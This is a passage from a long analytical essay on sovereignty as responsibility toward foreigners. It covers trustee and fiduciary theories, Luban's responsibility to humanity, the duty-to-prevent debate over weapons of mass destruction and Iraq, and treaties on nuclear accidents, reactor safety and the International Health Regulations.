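Some existing law supports this view. Benvenisti cites the doctrine that a state may not abuse its rights, and the rights of ships and travellers to pass through straits or across another state's land. Luban adds the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty among European and Central Asian countries, which requires each member to give information to citizens of the others. He also notes that World Trade Organization tribunals have read a ban on discriminating against foreigners as a duty to take their interests into account.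 The final report on Benvenisti's European research project, CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, concludes that the law already imposes such duties on states without acknowledging this view of sovereignty. That is probably fair for trade and the environment, where states have accepted detailed rules, but those rules are weak evidence of a general duty toward foreigners in fields without such rules.

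The word "trustee" has an ugly history, because colonial powers used it to justify ruling other peoples. Benvenisti keeps it partly because that history is a reminder that trustees abuse their power. People rely on trustees when they cannot check what someone else is doing or why, so he thinks a trustee bears the burden of proving that it serves the beneficiaries' interests. Normally a foreigner who complains about another state has to show that it has done something wrong, but Benvenisti would have the state explain itself first. This applies sovereignty as responsibility, in its strongest sense, to people who have never been to the country.

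### Can a state be a fiduciary for foreigners?

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent derive similar duties from the idea of a fiduciary, someone such as a guardian or company director who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Benvenisti cites their earlier work, in which they argue that the state is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its powers and that this relationship is the moral basis of human rights. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), they extended the idea beyond the state.

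Luban says their book focuses mainly on international organisations but also treats states as fiduciaries for humanity in some settings, including armed conflict, the detention of foreign nationals and the treatment of refugees. In most of these, a state has direct power over particular foreigners. It is harder to see someone on another continent as subject to a state's powers merely because a company in that state might harm her. Benvenisti's theory covers her more easily because he asks only whether a policy may affect her.

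Luban thinks the choice between "trustee" and "fiduciary" matters little for philosophy. In his view, both center on a responsibility to care for outsiders' interests that goes beyond the duty not to inflict unjustified harm and ordinary market dealings.

Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob object that fiduciary theory fits international law poorly. In Luban's summary of their article, *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), a fiduciary must give priority to the beneficiary's interests when deliberating. International law requires only that states comply, whatever their reasons. A government that closes its coal plants because gas has become cheaper meets an emissions target just as fully as one that closes them out of concern for Bangladesh. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied that Leib and Galoob's model of fiduciary relations was inaccurate.

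The point about compliance holds for many rules but does little to weaken the case for Benvenisti's duties, which draw on administrative law. Courts in that field often ask whether an agency heard the people affected and considered the relevant facts, and they can answer without knowing whether the officials cared. A state could likewise show that it had held a hearing and published its reasons, although no procedure can entirely prevent officials from making up their minds beforehand.

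An ordinary trustee has to put the beneficiary first, and this requirement causes more trouble for the analogy. Benvenisti lets a government put its own citizens first and, except in catastrophes, help foreigners only when doing so requires no sacrifice. A trustee who ran a family fund on those terms would soon be sued. The theory also has to deal with conflicts between citizens and foreigners, since it makes both groups beneficiaries of the same government. The duties themselves may be sensible, but calling governments "trustees" overstates them.

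### Responsibility to humanity

Luban offers the responsibility to humanity (R2H) as a broader doctrine than R2P, which he considers too narrow in three ways. R2P covers only the four crimes. It deals mainly with conflicts inside states, which suggests that governments have no responsibility to prevent wars between states except through the Security Council. It also draws attention to military intervention at the expense of milder remedies. R2H removes all three limits. Under R2H, a state must cooperate across borders to control threats to peace, and more generally it should consider the rest of the world in all its affairs.

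Luban took most of the threats from forecasts by military planners, while warning that long-range forecasts are almost certainly unreliable. Some of the threats are social, such as the violence that can follow when young men have no work, cities grow too fast to govern, or people flee land that climate change has made unliveable. Pandemics can bring panic and military responses as well as illness.

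Other threats come from technology. Luban sets nuclear war aside as too obvious to need discussion and concentrates on cheap, small-scale and dangerous technologies that states do not control. He takes this point from Gabriella Blum and Benjamin Wittes, who call the spread of these technologies "the democratization of violence". His examples include hacking tools that could disable hospitals and power grids, biological weapons against food crops, insect-sized drones that carry poison, and 3D-printed weapons. He also worries about states' own systems, such as automated missile defences that could escalate a conflict as trading programs trigger one another on the stock market.

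Luban argues that the existing human rights order is not enough to deal with these problems, even if all of them can be described as human rights problems. That order expects each state to protect rights within its own borders and gives other countries only a backup role. A state can do its part perfectly and still fail to protect its people from a virus that began somewhere else. Benvenisti worries that states have too much power over foreigners, while Luban's concern is that no state is powerful enough to control the danger. A government that heard foreigners and gave them reasons would therefore still not satisfy R2H if it did nothing about the threat. Luban expects governments to work with companies and civil society as well as with one another.

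Luban appeals to enlightened self-interest to explain why governments would cooperate. He argues that all peoples gain in the medium term from managing these threats, even if cooperation requires sacrifices in the short term. He therefore asks for more than Benvenisti's minimal duties, which only require governments to help when doing so involves no sacrifice. He also counts future generations among the people a government must serve.

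Luban borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which a person learns that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after their own death. Scheffler believes that much of what people do would then lose its meaning, from saving for their children's education to looking for a cure for cancer. Luban finds this plausible and takes it as a sign of how much the fate of later generations matters to people now.

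He admits that states will be tempted to let others do the work, as they are with climate treaties, and that overcoming this will take "great ingenuity in institutional design". The temptation is probably strongest when a government hopes to gain an advantage from what other countries fear. It may then disagree that the threat is shared, which makes the appeal to common interest much less persuasive.

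When a state fails in its responsibilities, Luban wants the usual response to be legal and political. This is partly a lesson from R2P. Arguments about military intervention have drawn attention away from prevention, such as development aid and help in building courts, and have let politicians who dislike sovereignty as responsibility dismiss the whole idea as a cover for aggression. R2H is also so broad that nearly every state falls short on some threat to peace, and if each shortfall could justify an attack, R2H would cause the wars that Luban hopes to prevent. He does not rule out force, but he gives no criteria for it, and the UN Charter's restrictions would still apply.

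Luban also accepts that R2H is not yet law. He wants these responsibilities to become legal obligations gradually, as institutions develop that can enforce them, but he says he does not know what those institutions will look like. The resulting duty is very broad but vague. A government could attend every conference on pandemics and contribute almost nothing, and Luban does not say how much cooperation is enough.

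The table sets these versions beside R2P as governments accepted it in 2005.

| Version | Duty toward | What a state must do | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2P (2005) | People on its territory | Protect them from four crimes | Help and peaceful pressure; force only through the Security Council |
| Responsible sovereignty | Its citizens and other states | Answer for effects abroad, negotiate rules, help weaker states | Scrutiny by shared institutions |
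| Sovereign obligation | Other states | Prevent harmful effects abroad, including some that private groups cause | Criticism, arbitration or sanctions, depending on the field; occasionally force |
| Trustee sovereignty | Everyone its policies may affect | Consider and hear them, give reasons, help where this costs nothing | Outside review, for example by courts |
| R2H | Humanity, including future generations | Cooperate against transnational threats to peace | Legal and political pressure |

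### "Trustees of humanity" in the 2025 climate opinion

In 2025 the phrase "trustees of humanity" appeared in an opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, on what states must do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion. It is advisory, so it does not itself bind states, but many of the rules the court interpreted do.

A commentary on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog quotes the court as saying that "present generations are trustees of humanity", with the task of preserving dignified living conditions. The court was explaining intergenerational equity, the principle of fairness between people now alive and those who come after them. Its trustees are therefore generations, and the beneficiaries are mainly people not yet born, whereas Benvenisti's theory treats governments as trustees and he has foreigners living today most in mind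 as beneficiaries.

The phrase carries little legal weight by itself. According to the same commentary, the court treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting the applicable rules and said it does not create obligations of its own. The court repeated this for the climate treaties. In paragraph 178 of the opinion, as published by the United Nations, it listed intergenerational equity among several principles that "do not constitute standalone obligations" under those treaties but guide their interpretation. In paragraph 182, it added that equity and intergenerational equity are to be taken into account when interpreting the treaties.

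A government therefore does not break the law simply by being a bad trustee. A complainant first has to find a treaty article or a rule of customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding. The idea of trusteeship may help to settle what an unclear rule requires, but it does not create an obligation where no rule exists.

The firmer parts of the opinion rest on the climate treaties and on customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate, as Jannika Jahn and Nele Suchantke explain in *From Carbon Sovereignty to Trusteeship of the Climate Commons* (2025). The duty of prevention requires a state to regulate private companies as well as its own conduct. On climate change, the court called cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". States may choose how to cooperate, but they must act in good faith and with due diligence.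 So for the environment at least, something like Luban's duty to cooperate is already law, though the court did not derive it from the idea of trusteeship.

Jahn and Suchantke nevertheless see trusteeship as central to the opinion. They argue that the court moved the role of trustee from present generations to states when it went on to say that states must give due regard to future generations in exercising sovereign rights that affect the climate. They add that states also act as trustees of the international community. The first claim stays fairly close to the court's reasoning, but the second is more their own interpretation, based on the court's description of climate change as a "common concern of humankind" and on a tradition of thought about common ownership in which they include Benvenisti.

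In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) sees a "striking convergence" between the court's position and his own theory. He argues that the court supported him by rejecting the idea that sovereign responsibility is purely domestic, placing sovereignty within a broader order of norms and requiring states to have regard for others. He also argues that trusteeship can settle when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question the court left open.

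He is right that the opinion fits his theory better than it fits sovereignty as control. But the court could reach the same results from treaties and custom without adopting the theory, and he is bound to notice the resemblance more than other readers do. The essay's subtitle describes a move from "juridical metaphor to legal concept". The court treats intergenerational equity as an aid to interpretation, which is more than a metaphor but much less than a duty, so that move is at best half complete.

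The court was most cautious about foreigners with claims of their own, the people who matter most to Benvenisti. Jamali points out in *Caution and Silence* that the court avoided saying whether a state's human rights obligations apply beyond its borders, and noted only that human rights treaties and customary law differ in scope. Jamali regards this as an opening for future argument. The court did hold that any state may invoke another's responsibility for failing to protect the climate, even if it has suffered no injury itself. A woman whose island is disappearing under the sea therefore cannot use the opinion to establish a human rights claim against a distant polluting state, but her government or any other can bring a complaint against that state.

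## Can the doctrine justify stopping a state from acquiring dangerous weapons?

Benvenisti, Luban and the Brookings writers relied mainly on negotiation, review and legal pressure to hold a state to its duties toward outsiders. But during the dispute over Iraq, other American writers used the idea of responsible sovereignty to argue that states may use coercion, and if necessary war, to keep certain governments from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD).

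Haass applied conditional sovereignty to weapons acquisition in January 2003, two months before the US-led invasion of Iraq, when he was director of policy planning at the US State Department. He told an audience at Georgetown University that sovereignty was "not a blank check" and that regimes with a history of aggression and support for terrorism would "jeopardize their sovereign immunity" if they pursued WMD. Other states, he said, could then destroy the capability while it was still being developed. This position is more permissive about force than the "sovereign obligation" he developed later. He wanted a high threshold for armed intervention but said little about who would decide when a state had crossed it.

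### The duty to prevent

A year later, *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) turned the idea into a full proposal. Lee Feinstein worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter was a dean at Princeton and president of the American Society of International Law. They rejected President George W. Bush's policy of striking first without allies, but thought its biggest problem might be that it did "not go far enough". They wanted states to accept a collective duty to keep WMD from "rulers without internal checks on their power".

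The 2001 commission had argued that other states must step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass killing. Feinstein and Slaughter reasoned that WMD also threaten mass killing when held by a ruler whom nobody can restrain, and that it makes no difference to the victims whether a regime executes them over several years or a bomb kills them in an instant. They concluded that states had a duty to prevent killing by such weapons as well, and they called this duty a corollary of R2P.

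Under R2P, outsiders have a residual responsibility because the state has failed in a duty of its own. Feinstein and Slaughter leave a gap in their argument by not identifying the duty that a government breaches when it seeks these weapons. They base the outsiders' duty on the size of the danger instead, and they admit that some of the regimes they had in mind had stayed partly within the rules.

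Their proposal aimed to control the people who hold the weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It called for early action, most of it well short of force, and for states to act collectively through a global or regional organisation.

Feinstein and Slaughter distinguished open societies from closed ones, and denied that they were sorting good governments from bad, or even democracies from the rest. In an open society, they argued, opponents can scrutinise and resist what the government does. Political change can also lead a country to abandon its nuclear ambitions, as in Argentina and Brazil, or even its weapons, as in South Africa. In a closed society, outsiders may discover the danger too late, and nobody inside can stop the ruler, however reckless. They would also have applied the duty to states that sponsor terrorism and seek WMD.

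Feinstein and Slaughter criticized the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, for treating North Korea "as if it were Norway". The treaty's members can act against a state only once there is clear evidence of a breach, and by then it may be too late. They compared their approach to gun control, which bans the most dangerous weapons and places stricter limits on people with criminal records.

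The Security Council could already declare such a regime's weapons programme a threat to peace and act under Chapter VII. Feinstein and Slaughter thought that recognising a duty to prevent would make early action the normal response and "shift the burden of proof from suspicious nations to suspected nations". Under that duty, a government that could not clear itself of suspicion might face sanctions or an attack. Benvenisti also expects governments to justify themselves to outsiders, but he would subject governments that do not to monitoring and review.

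The measures they listed begin with incentives. A state that wants weapons because it feels threatened might accept security guarantees, while one that sells missile technology for cash might prefer aid or trade. Other states could bar a regime from civilian nuclear projects, which had provided cover for weapons work in Iraq and Iran. They could cut off its finances, penalise its rulers and their families, intercept shipments, prosecute leaders for atrocities or support nonviolent opposition movements. Force might mean helping to intercept a cargo, striking a particular facility or, as a last resort, waging a broader military campaign. Any use of force would have to be proportionate, a last resort and have a reasonable chance of success, conditions much like the commission's 2001 criteria.

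The Security Council would be the preferred authority. If it were paralysed, states should turn to the regional organisation most affected by the threat, and then to another with broad membership, such as NATO. They should consider a coalition of the willing or action by a single state only after trying these options in good faith.

The duty would not apply to every closed society. Feinstein and Slaughter wrote that it applied to "Kim Jong Il's North Korea, but not to Hu Jintao's ...". Their reason was practical, since they thought the duty should apply only where it could do some good. *A Duty to Prevent*, a shorter version of the article, added that preventive measures are easier to take against a small country than against a major power. But Mao's China, which tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, fits their description of the danger almost perfectly. Feinstein and Slaughter exempted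 China even from the duty's peaceful measures, whereas the 2001 commission had ruled out only war against the Council's permanent members.

### Evans's reply

Gareth Evans answered on 1 April 2004, at a conference of the society that Slaughter headed. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) agreed that the NPT was seriously flawed, because a member can develop most of what it needs for a bomb and then leave the treaty without an effective penalty. He also welcomed the emphasis on incentives and on force as a last resort, but he raised five objections.

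Evans first objected to the proposal's focus on regimes. He thought that judging people by what they are, rather than by what they do or are demonstrably likely to do, put the rule of law at risk. The proposal was not aimed at open societies, though an open society might behave just as badly with WMD. The comparison with gun control supports his objection, because a criminal record is a record of conduct, whereas a ruler can lack internal checks without having attacked anyone or broken a treaty.

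Evans also thought Feinstein and Slaughter set the bar for coercion too low. He accepted that capacity and intent together can amount to a threat that justifies coercion through the Council, and ultimately military action, but he wanted credible evidence of both. He accused them of treating Saddam Hussein's absolute power, past behaviour and stated intentions as enough to justify intervention. This is a little harsh. They had complained that existing law kept the United States from making that argument, and for Iraq itself they recommended inspectors and a prosecution. Still, they never say how much more evidence a state would need before moving from inspections to bombing.

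Evans was willing to consider action before an attack was imminent, but the threat still "must be real", and proving that is as hard as proving that an attack is close. He proposed that the less imminent a threat is, and the weaker the evidence for it, the more multilateral support any coercive action needs.

Evans then objected that Feinstein and Slaughter were too quick to bypass the Security Council. He argued that regional organisations should always have its support, "even if only after the event", and that most countries outside NATO would dislike giving that alliance an open-ended mandate. The two sides were closer than they sounded, since Evans's commission had left room for regional action with later approval. But the commission never endorsed a coalition acting on its own, which Feinstein and Slaughter kept as a final option.

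Evans's most serious objection was that the duty to prevent was not a corollary of R2P and could destroy it. The commission was trying to fill a gap in the law, because the UN Charter offers little basis for intervening against atrocities inside a country. But the Charter already has rules on self-defence and international threats, and Feinstein and Slaughter wanted to stretch them. Evans also found no limit in the duty to prevent comparable to the commission's just-cause condition, and feared that governments would reject R2P if they thought the two ideas went together.

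He exaggerated when he said that "all bets seem to be off" once peaceful measures had failed, because Feinstein and Slaughter did limit how states may use force. But they set no threshold of harm, so a regime that might be acquiring WMD could qualify as a target long before anyone was in immediate danger.

Evans preferred rules that give every country the same legal duties, whether it is Norway or North Korea. He wanted tighter regulation of nuclear fuel production, stricter export controls, lawful ways to intercept shipments, a treaty to end production of material for bombs, and penalties for leaving the NPT. Later that month the Security Council moved in this direction with Resolution 1540, which placed duties on all states. Evans also wanted the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals and stop developing new weapons. He thought governments usually seek WMD for defence, prestige or domestic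 reasons, and that proud countries such as India resent rules that permanently give them a lower status.

A weakness of universal rules is that they are slow to negotiate, and the governments that cause the most concern may refuse to join. But such rules don't require inspectors to give every country equal attention. In 2003 Iran drew special scrutiny after the discovery of a secret enrichment programme. Feinstein and Slaughter thought Iran's repression and support for terrorism also justified treating it differently, but the secret programme alone would have justified that.

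### Iraq and the burden of proof

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could assemble a bomb by the end of the decade. They believed it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President Bush, later examined these judgements, and its *Case Study* concluded that they "were all wrong".

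The analysts had started from the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq was probably hiding something, since it had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. Over time they came to presume this was true, and they "shifted the burden of proof" by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, although the tubes matched the material and dimensions of those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. Almost all the information on supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

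Feinstein and Slaughter wanted to make a similar shift a principle of world politics. A government can be legally required to open its sites and records without anyone having to treat a missing record as proof of guilt, but the two were hard to separate in Iraq. Saddam already bore this burden because the Security Council had imposed special restrictions after his earlier nuclear programme and use of chemical weapons. In January 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, insisted that the latest resolution was about Iraq disclosing its weapons, not about inspectors finding new evidence, according to the State Department's *Powell Says Iraq Poses Threat to Peace, Security of All Nations* (2003). UN inspectors had found no sign of stockpiles or revived programmes, but Arms Control Today reports that they could not account for everything.

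Iraq would have had great difficulty proving that it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the accompanying findings that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards, and had ordered officials to erase the evidence of the biological programme. Even with the country under occupation, the investigators could not document that all the biological stocks were gone. Saddam's years of lying were a large part of the reason, but the case shows that a government can be telling the truth about what it has now and still be unable to prove it.

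Feinstein and Slaughter wrote when American searchers had found traces of old programmes but no weapons. They thought inspectors would likewise have found Iraq's "intention and capacity to build WMD, but no existing stocks". The survey group's later findings partly support this view. Saddam did want to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan and the investigators relied heavily on interviews with detained officials. He had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily declined, but Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months.

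The White House's *Global Message* (2004) summed up these findings by saying Saddam had "retained the intent and capability for WMD". If a chemical industry that could switch to making weapons counts as capability, many countries have it, and the case against them would depend almost entirely on their rulers' intentions. Evans was right that this is too low a standard for using force.

Iraq also provides the best argument against waiting for clear proof. In November 1990, American analysts did not expect it to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its programme was much larger than they had thought and that Iraq, according to the WMD Commission, "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". Saddam could have acquired a nuclear weapon if other states had insisted on clear proof before acting.

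The kind of early collective pressure that Feinstein and Slaughter recommended contained Saddam after 1991. Inspectors forced Iraq to admit its nuclear programme and destroy or surrender parts of it, and Saddam avoided restarting weapons work largely because he wanted sanctions lifted. The pressure was weakening by 2000 and might not have lasted. But it had begun as a response to the invasion of Kuwait and to illegal weapons programmes, so it didn't require anyone to decide whether Saddam's form of government made him dangerous.

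Feinstein and Slaughter also do not make clear how a suspected state could clear its name. They asked whether, if inspectors had found no weapons stocks in Iraq, it would have been right to send them home and leave the regime intact, and plainly thought it would not. If the danger lies in who rules, a clean inspection cannot remove it. They praised Libya's agreement to dismantle its nuclear programme, which left its dictator in power, so they must have thought some regimes could satisfy the duty, but they gave no standard for doing so.

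Evans's rule about multilateral support holds up fairly well in the Iraq case. It would have helped because France, Germany and Russia wanted more inspections, and the United States would have had to wait for the results if it had needed their agreement. But many governments together can still get the facts wrong, and other major intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had WMD. Some independent check on the evidence seems necessary too, as in Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's scheme, published by the Carnegie Council, for making states answer for both proposing and opposing preventive war.

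### Judging conduct instead of regimes

The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) drops the focus on unchecked rulers, so it helps test whether a better proposal could avoid Evans's objections. It argues that every state has a responsibility to prevent developments on its territory that threaten the security of others. Its examples include failing to protect weapons from theft, harbouring terrorists and failing to stop the spread of dangerous diseases. Under this proposal, if a state does not act, the responsibility passes to other states, which may use preventive force.

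This version adds the duty that Feinstein and Slaughter left out. It also largely answers the complaint about judging regimes, since it would also apply to a democracy with a badly guarded laboratory. Regime type still affects who judges, however, because the essay would let a coalition of democracies decide if the Security Council and regional organisations failed to act. Evans's objection to bypassing the Council therefore applies to both proposals. Only Feinstein and Slaughter exempt China, but dropping the exemption would change little in practice. States will rarely use force against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, whatever the law allows.

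The problem of proof affects any attempt to act before harm occurs, because the evidence is usually weakest when action would be easiest. Asking an innocent state for records or an inspection may cause some expense and resentment, but bombing it kills people over a mistake. Evans's objections are therefore strongest against force and much weaker against demands for information, even where the danger is the same. A low standard of proof is also easier to defend for an inspection than for an invasion.

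The threat to R2P also comes from any extension that uses its name to justify force. Evans's fear did not come true, since governments accepted R2P the following year. But they accepted only the narrow version and never tried the combination he had warned against, so R2P's survival doesn't prove him wrong.

### Later views

Slaughter changed her mind about part of the proposal within a year. In early 2003 she had thought the invasion of Iraq illegal but potentially legitimate, depending on whether the coalition found WMD, whether Iraqis welcomed it and how soon it returned to the UN. By December 2004, in *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter (2004) considered the invasion both illegal and illegitimate, and wrote that the United States had offered the world "a false warrant". She still supported a duty to prevent, directed at states without internal checks and backed by a credible threat of force.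 But she now thought that states seeking to use force should wait and try something else if they could not persuade a majority of the Council and avoid a veto.

This brought her much closer to Evans on who may authorise force. She left an exception for vetoes "clearly motivated by countervailing political interests", which could cover many cases because governments often think this of one another's vetoes. Feinstein did not sign the essay, so it is evidence only of Slaughter's view.

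Evans sat on the UN panel that concluded in December 2004 that the Security Council could authorise preventive force against a threat that was not yet imminent, but that individual states could not decide this for themselves. He kept to this position after the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leaders and its missile and nuclear programmes on 28 February 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, 2026). In *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?* (2026), he argued that Iran had posed no threat imminent or large enough to justify the attack without the Council's approval. He allowed that an illegal war can sometimes be morally defensible, as many people thought the Kosovo intervention was, but did not think this one met the conditions.

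The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, warned that when nuclear-armed states attack a country without nuclear weapons, other governments may conclude that they need such weapons for protection. Evans's five objections had not covered this problem. North Korea, which Feinstein and Slaughter had named as a target of the duty to prevent, has since built a nuclear arsenal, and its rulers could reasonably think that the arsenal has kept them safe.

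## Which duties have states accepted for reactors, pathogens and weapons materials?

Evans wanted rules that bind Norway and North Korea alike, and some such rules exist. Governments accepted responsibility for dangers inside their borders after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network in 2004. They mostly agreed to give warnings, regulate companies and write reports. They were far less willing to accept outside inspections without their permission or to obey outside orders to stop an activity.

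### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no other country. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Swedes worked out that the source was abroad. That evening, Moscow released a few sentences about an accident. By then, governments downwind had lost two days in which they could have kept cattle indoors and warned people about fresh milk.

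No general treaty had required the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl accident sooner. Governments adopted one within five months, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, helped by calling for an early warning system in May. Governments agreed in the convention's preamble that states need to provide information "as early as possible" to limit the harm across borders.

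The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. It covers both government and private facilities. The state must promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then share any other information that would help them protect people. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

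The IAEA relays this information but has no power under the convention to investigate. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins, and the convention contains no penalties. The convention's main weakness is that the state where the accident happened judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied there had been an accident, and no government reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia may not have breached the convention, but other countries had no way to find out what had happened.

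### Peer review of reactors

Notification helps only after an accident. A second treaty, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), aims to prevent accidents at civilian nuclear power plants. States negotiated it after the Soviet bloc collapsed, when Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe. Each member must take the legal and regulatory steps needed to carry out its obligations, and must report on them before each review meeting. It must also license its plants and keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. If a member cannot make an old plant safe enough, it must plan to close the plant, though it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when deciding how soon.

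A government that wants to build a plant must also consult neighbouring members that the plant is likely to affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to assess the danger for themselves. The neighbours cannot veto the plant, but the duty to consult and inform them is close to what Benvenisti thinks a trustee owes to foreigners.

Members review one another's reports, send written questions and discuss the answers at meetings no more than three years apart. The discussions are confidential, and members who disagree about what the treaty means can only consult one another. This peer review probably works well for a government that wants safe reactors but lacks money or skill. It is much weaker against a government that hides a problem or thinks the risk acceptable.

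The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* reaffirms that responsibility for safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". Deng used the word "responsibility" to open a state to outside scrutiny, but here it serves partly to limit what outsiders may do, because it leaves that state in charge. The treaty could not take effect until seventeen states with a working reactor had joined, so countries without reactors could not bring it into force by themselves.

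After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the rules stricter. It would have required designers of new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and owners of existing plants to move toward the same standard where they reasonably could. The United States was among the opponents. In 2015 the members adopted the aim in a non-binding declaration instead.

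### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has overseen binding rules on infectious disease since 1951, but by the end of the century they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002, China broke no WHO rule by waiting until February 2003 to report it. The disease spread to more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people. In 2005 WHO's members rewrote the rules as the International Health Regulations, which now have 197 parties.

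The Regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its source, so they apply to laboratory escapes as well as natural outbreaks. A government must assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours and keep sending information. The 24 hours start when officials have assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a slow or reluctant government has some room to delay notification.

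Governments also promised to build "core capacities", such as laboratories and trained staff, for detecting outbreaks and responding to them. They had five years to do this, with extensions available, but only about a fifth said they had succeeded by the first deadline in 2012. Many of the rest were poor, and the Regulations had not created a fund to help them.

WHO has more independence here than the IAEA has under the two nuclear conventions. It can act on information from other sources, such as doctors or the press, and a government must then reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The Director-General can also declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts and the country where it began, even if that country objects.

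But WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its consent. The Regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", set no penalty for breach and affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. WHO can therefore contradict a government in public, which may cost it a good deal in lost travel and trade, but cannot force the government to comply.

### Indonesia's virus samples

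Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. WHO's network of laboratories needed the samples to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She complained that poor countries were giving their viruses away and companies were turning them into vaccines those countries could not afford. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the virus, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that recognises states' rights over their biological resources.

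American officials argued that withholding samples violated the Health Regulations. That is doubtful, because the Regulations require a government to share "public health information", including laboratory results, but do not mention virus samples. The moral argument against Indonesia was stronger. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, a delay in making a vaccine would have harmed everyone, and poor countries probably most of all. Still, Indonesia had a real grievance, and rich countries probably would not have dealt with it so soon if Indonesia had kept sending samples.

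In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework that covers only pandemic influenza. Companies that receive samples from WHO's network of influenza laboratories sign contracts promising benefits such as donated vaccine or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network help pay for it.

The dispute complicates the idea that a state simply owes outsiders information about dangers on its territory. Indonesia was asking what it would get in return. The Brookings idea of a "responsibility to build" offered an answer, but the 2005 Regulations contained little more than a promise to collaborate.

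### COVID-19

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the website of the city's health commission. It asked China for verification the next day and received details on 3 January, although the Regulations require states to provide the information they already have within a day. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before the genome became public on 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

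China was slow, but many governments did little in February 2020 even though they had been warned. Most also restricted travel against WHO's advice, which gave other countries a reason to hesitate before reporting. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told WHO about a new variant, later named Omicron, and within days much of the world had closed its borders to travellers from southern Africa. A state that fulfils its duty to notify accepts a certain and immediate loss so that others can avoid a possible one, and the Regulations do not compensate it.

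WHO has no right to enter a country, and this mattered most in the search for the origin of the virus. An international team went to Wuhan early in 2021 on terms negotiated with China, and WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data. That July, China rejected a plan for further work that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The Regulations allowed it to refuse, and the origin remains in dispute.

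### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed broad amendments to strengthen the Regulations, and other countries added hundreds of suggestions. Developing countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines and funding, while the United States and the European Union wanted a body that would press governments to comply. WHO's members adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024. It added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", made equity and solidarity guiding principles, and provided for coordinating existing sources of funding without creating a new one.

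The package created a committee to help governments carry out the Regulations, rather than a compliance body. The committee first met at the end of August 2026. Its draft terms of reference described work based on "collaboration and peer-learning approaches", much like what states had settled for on reactors. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, criticised the draft for weakening governments' oversight of WHO's secretariat.

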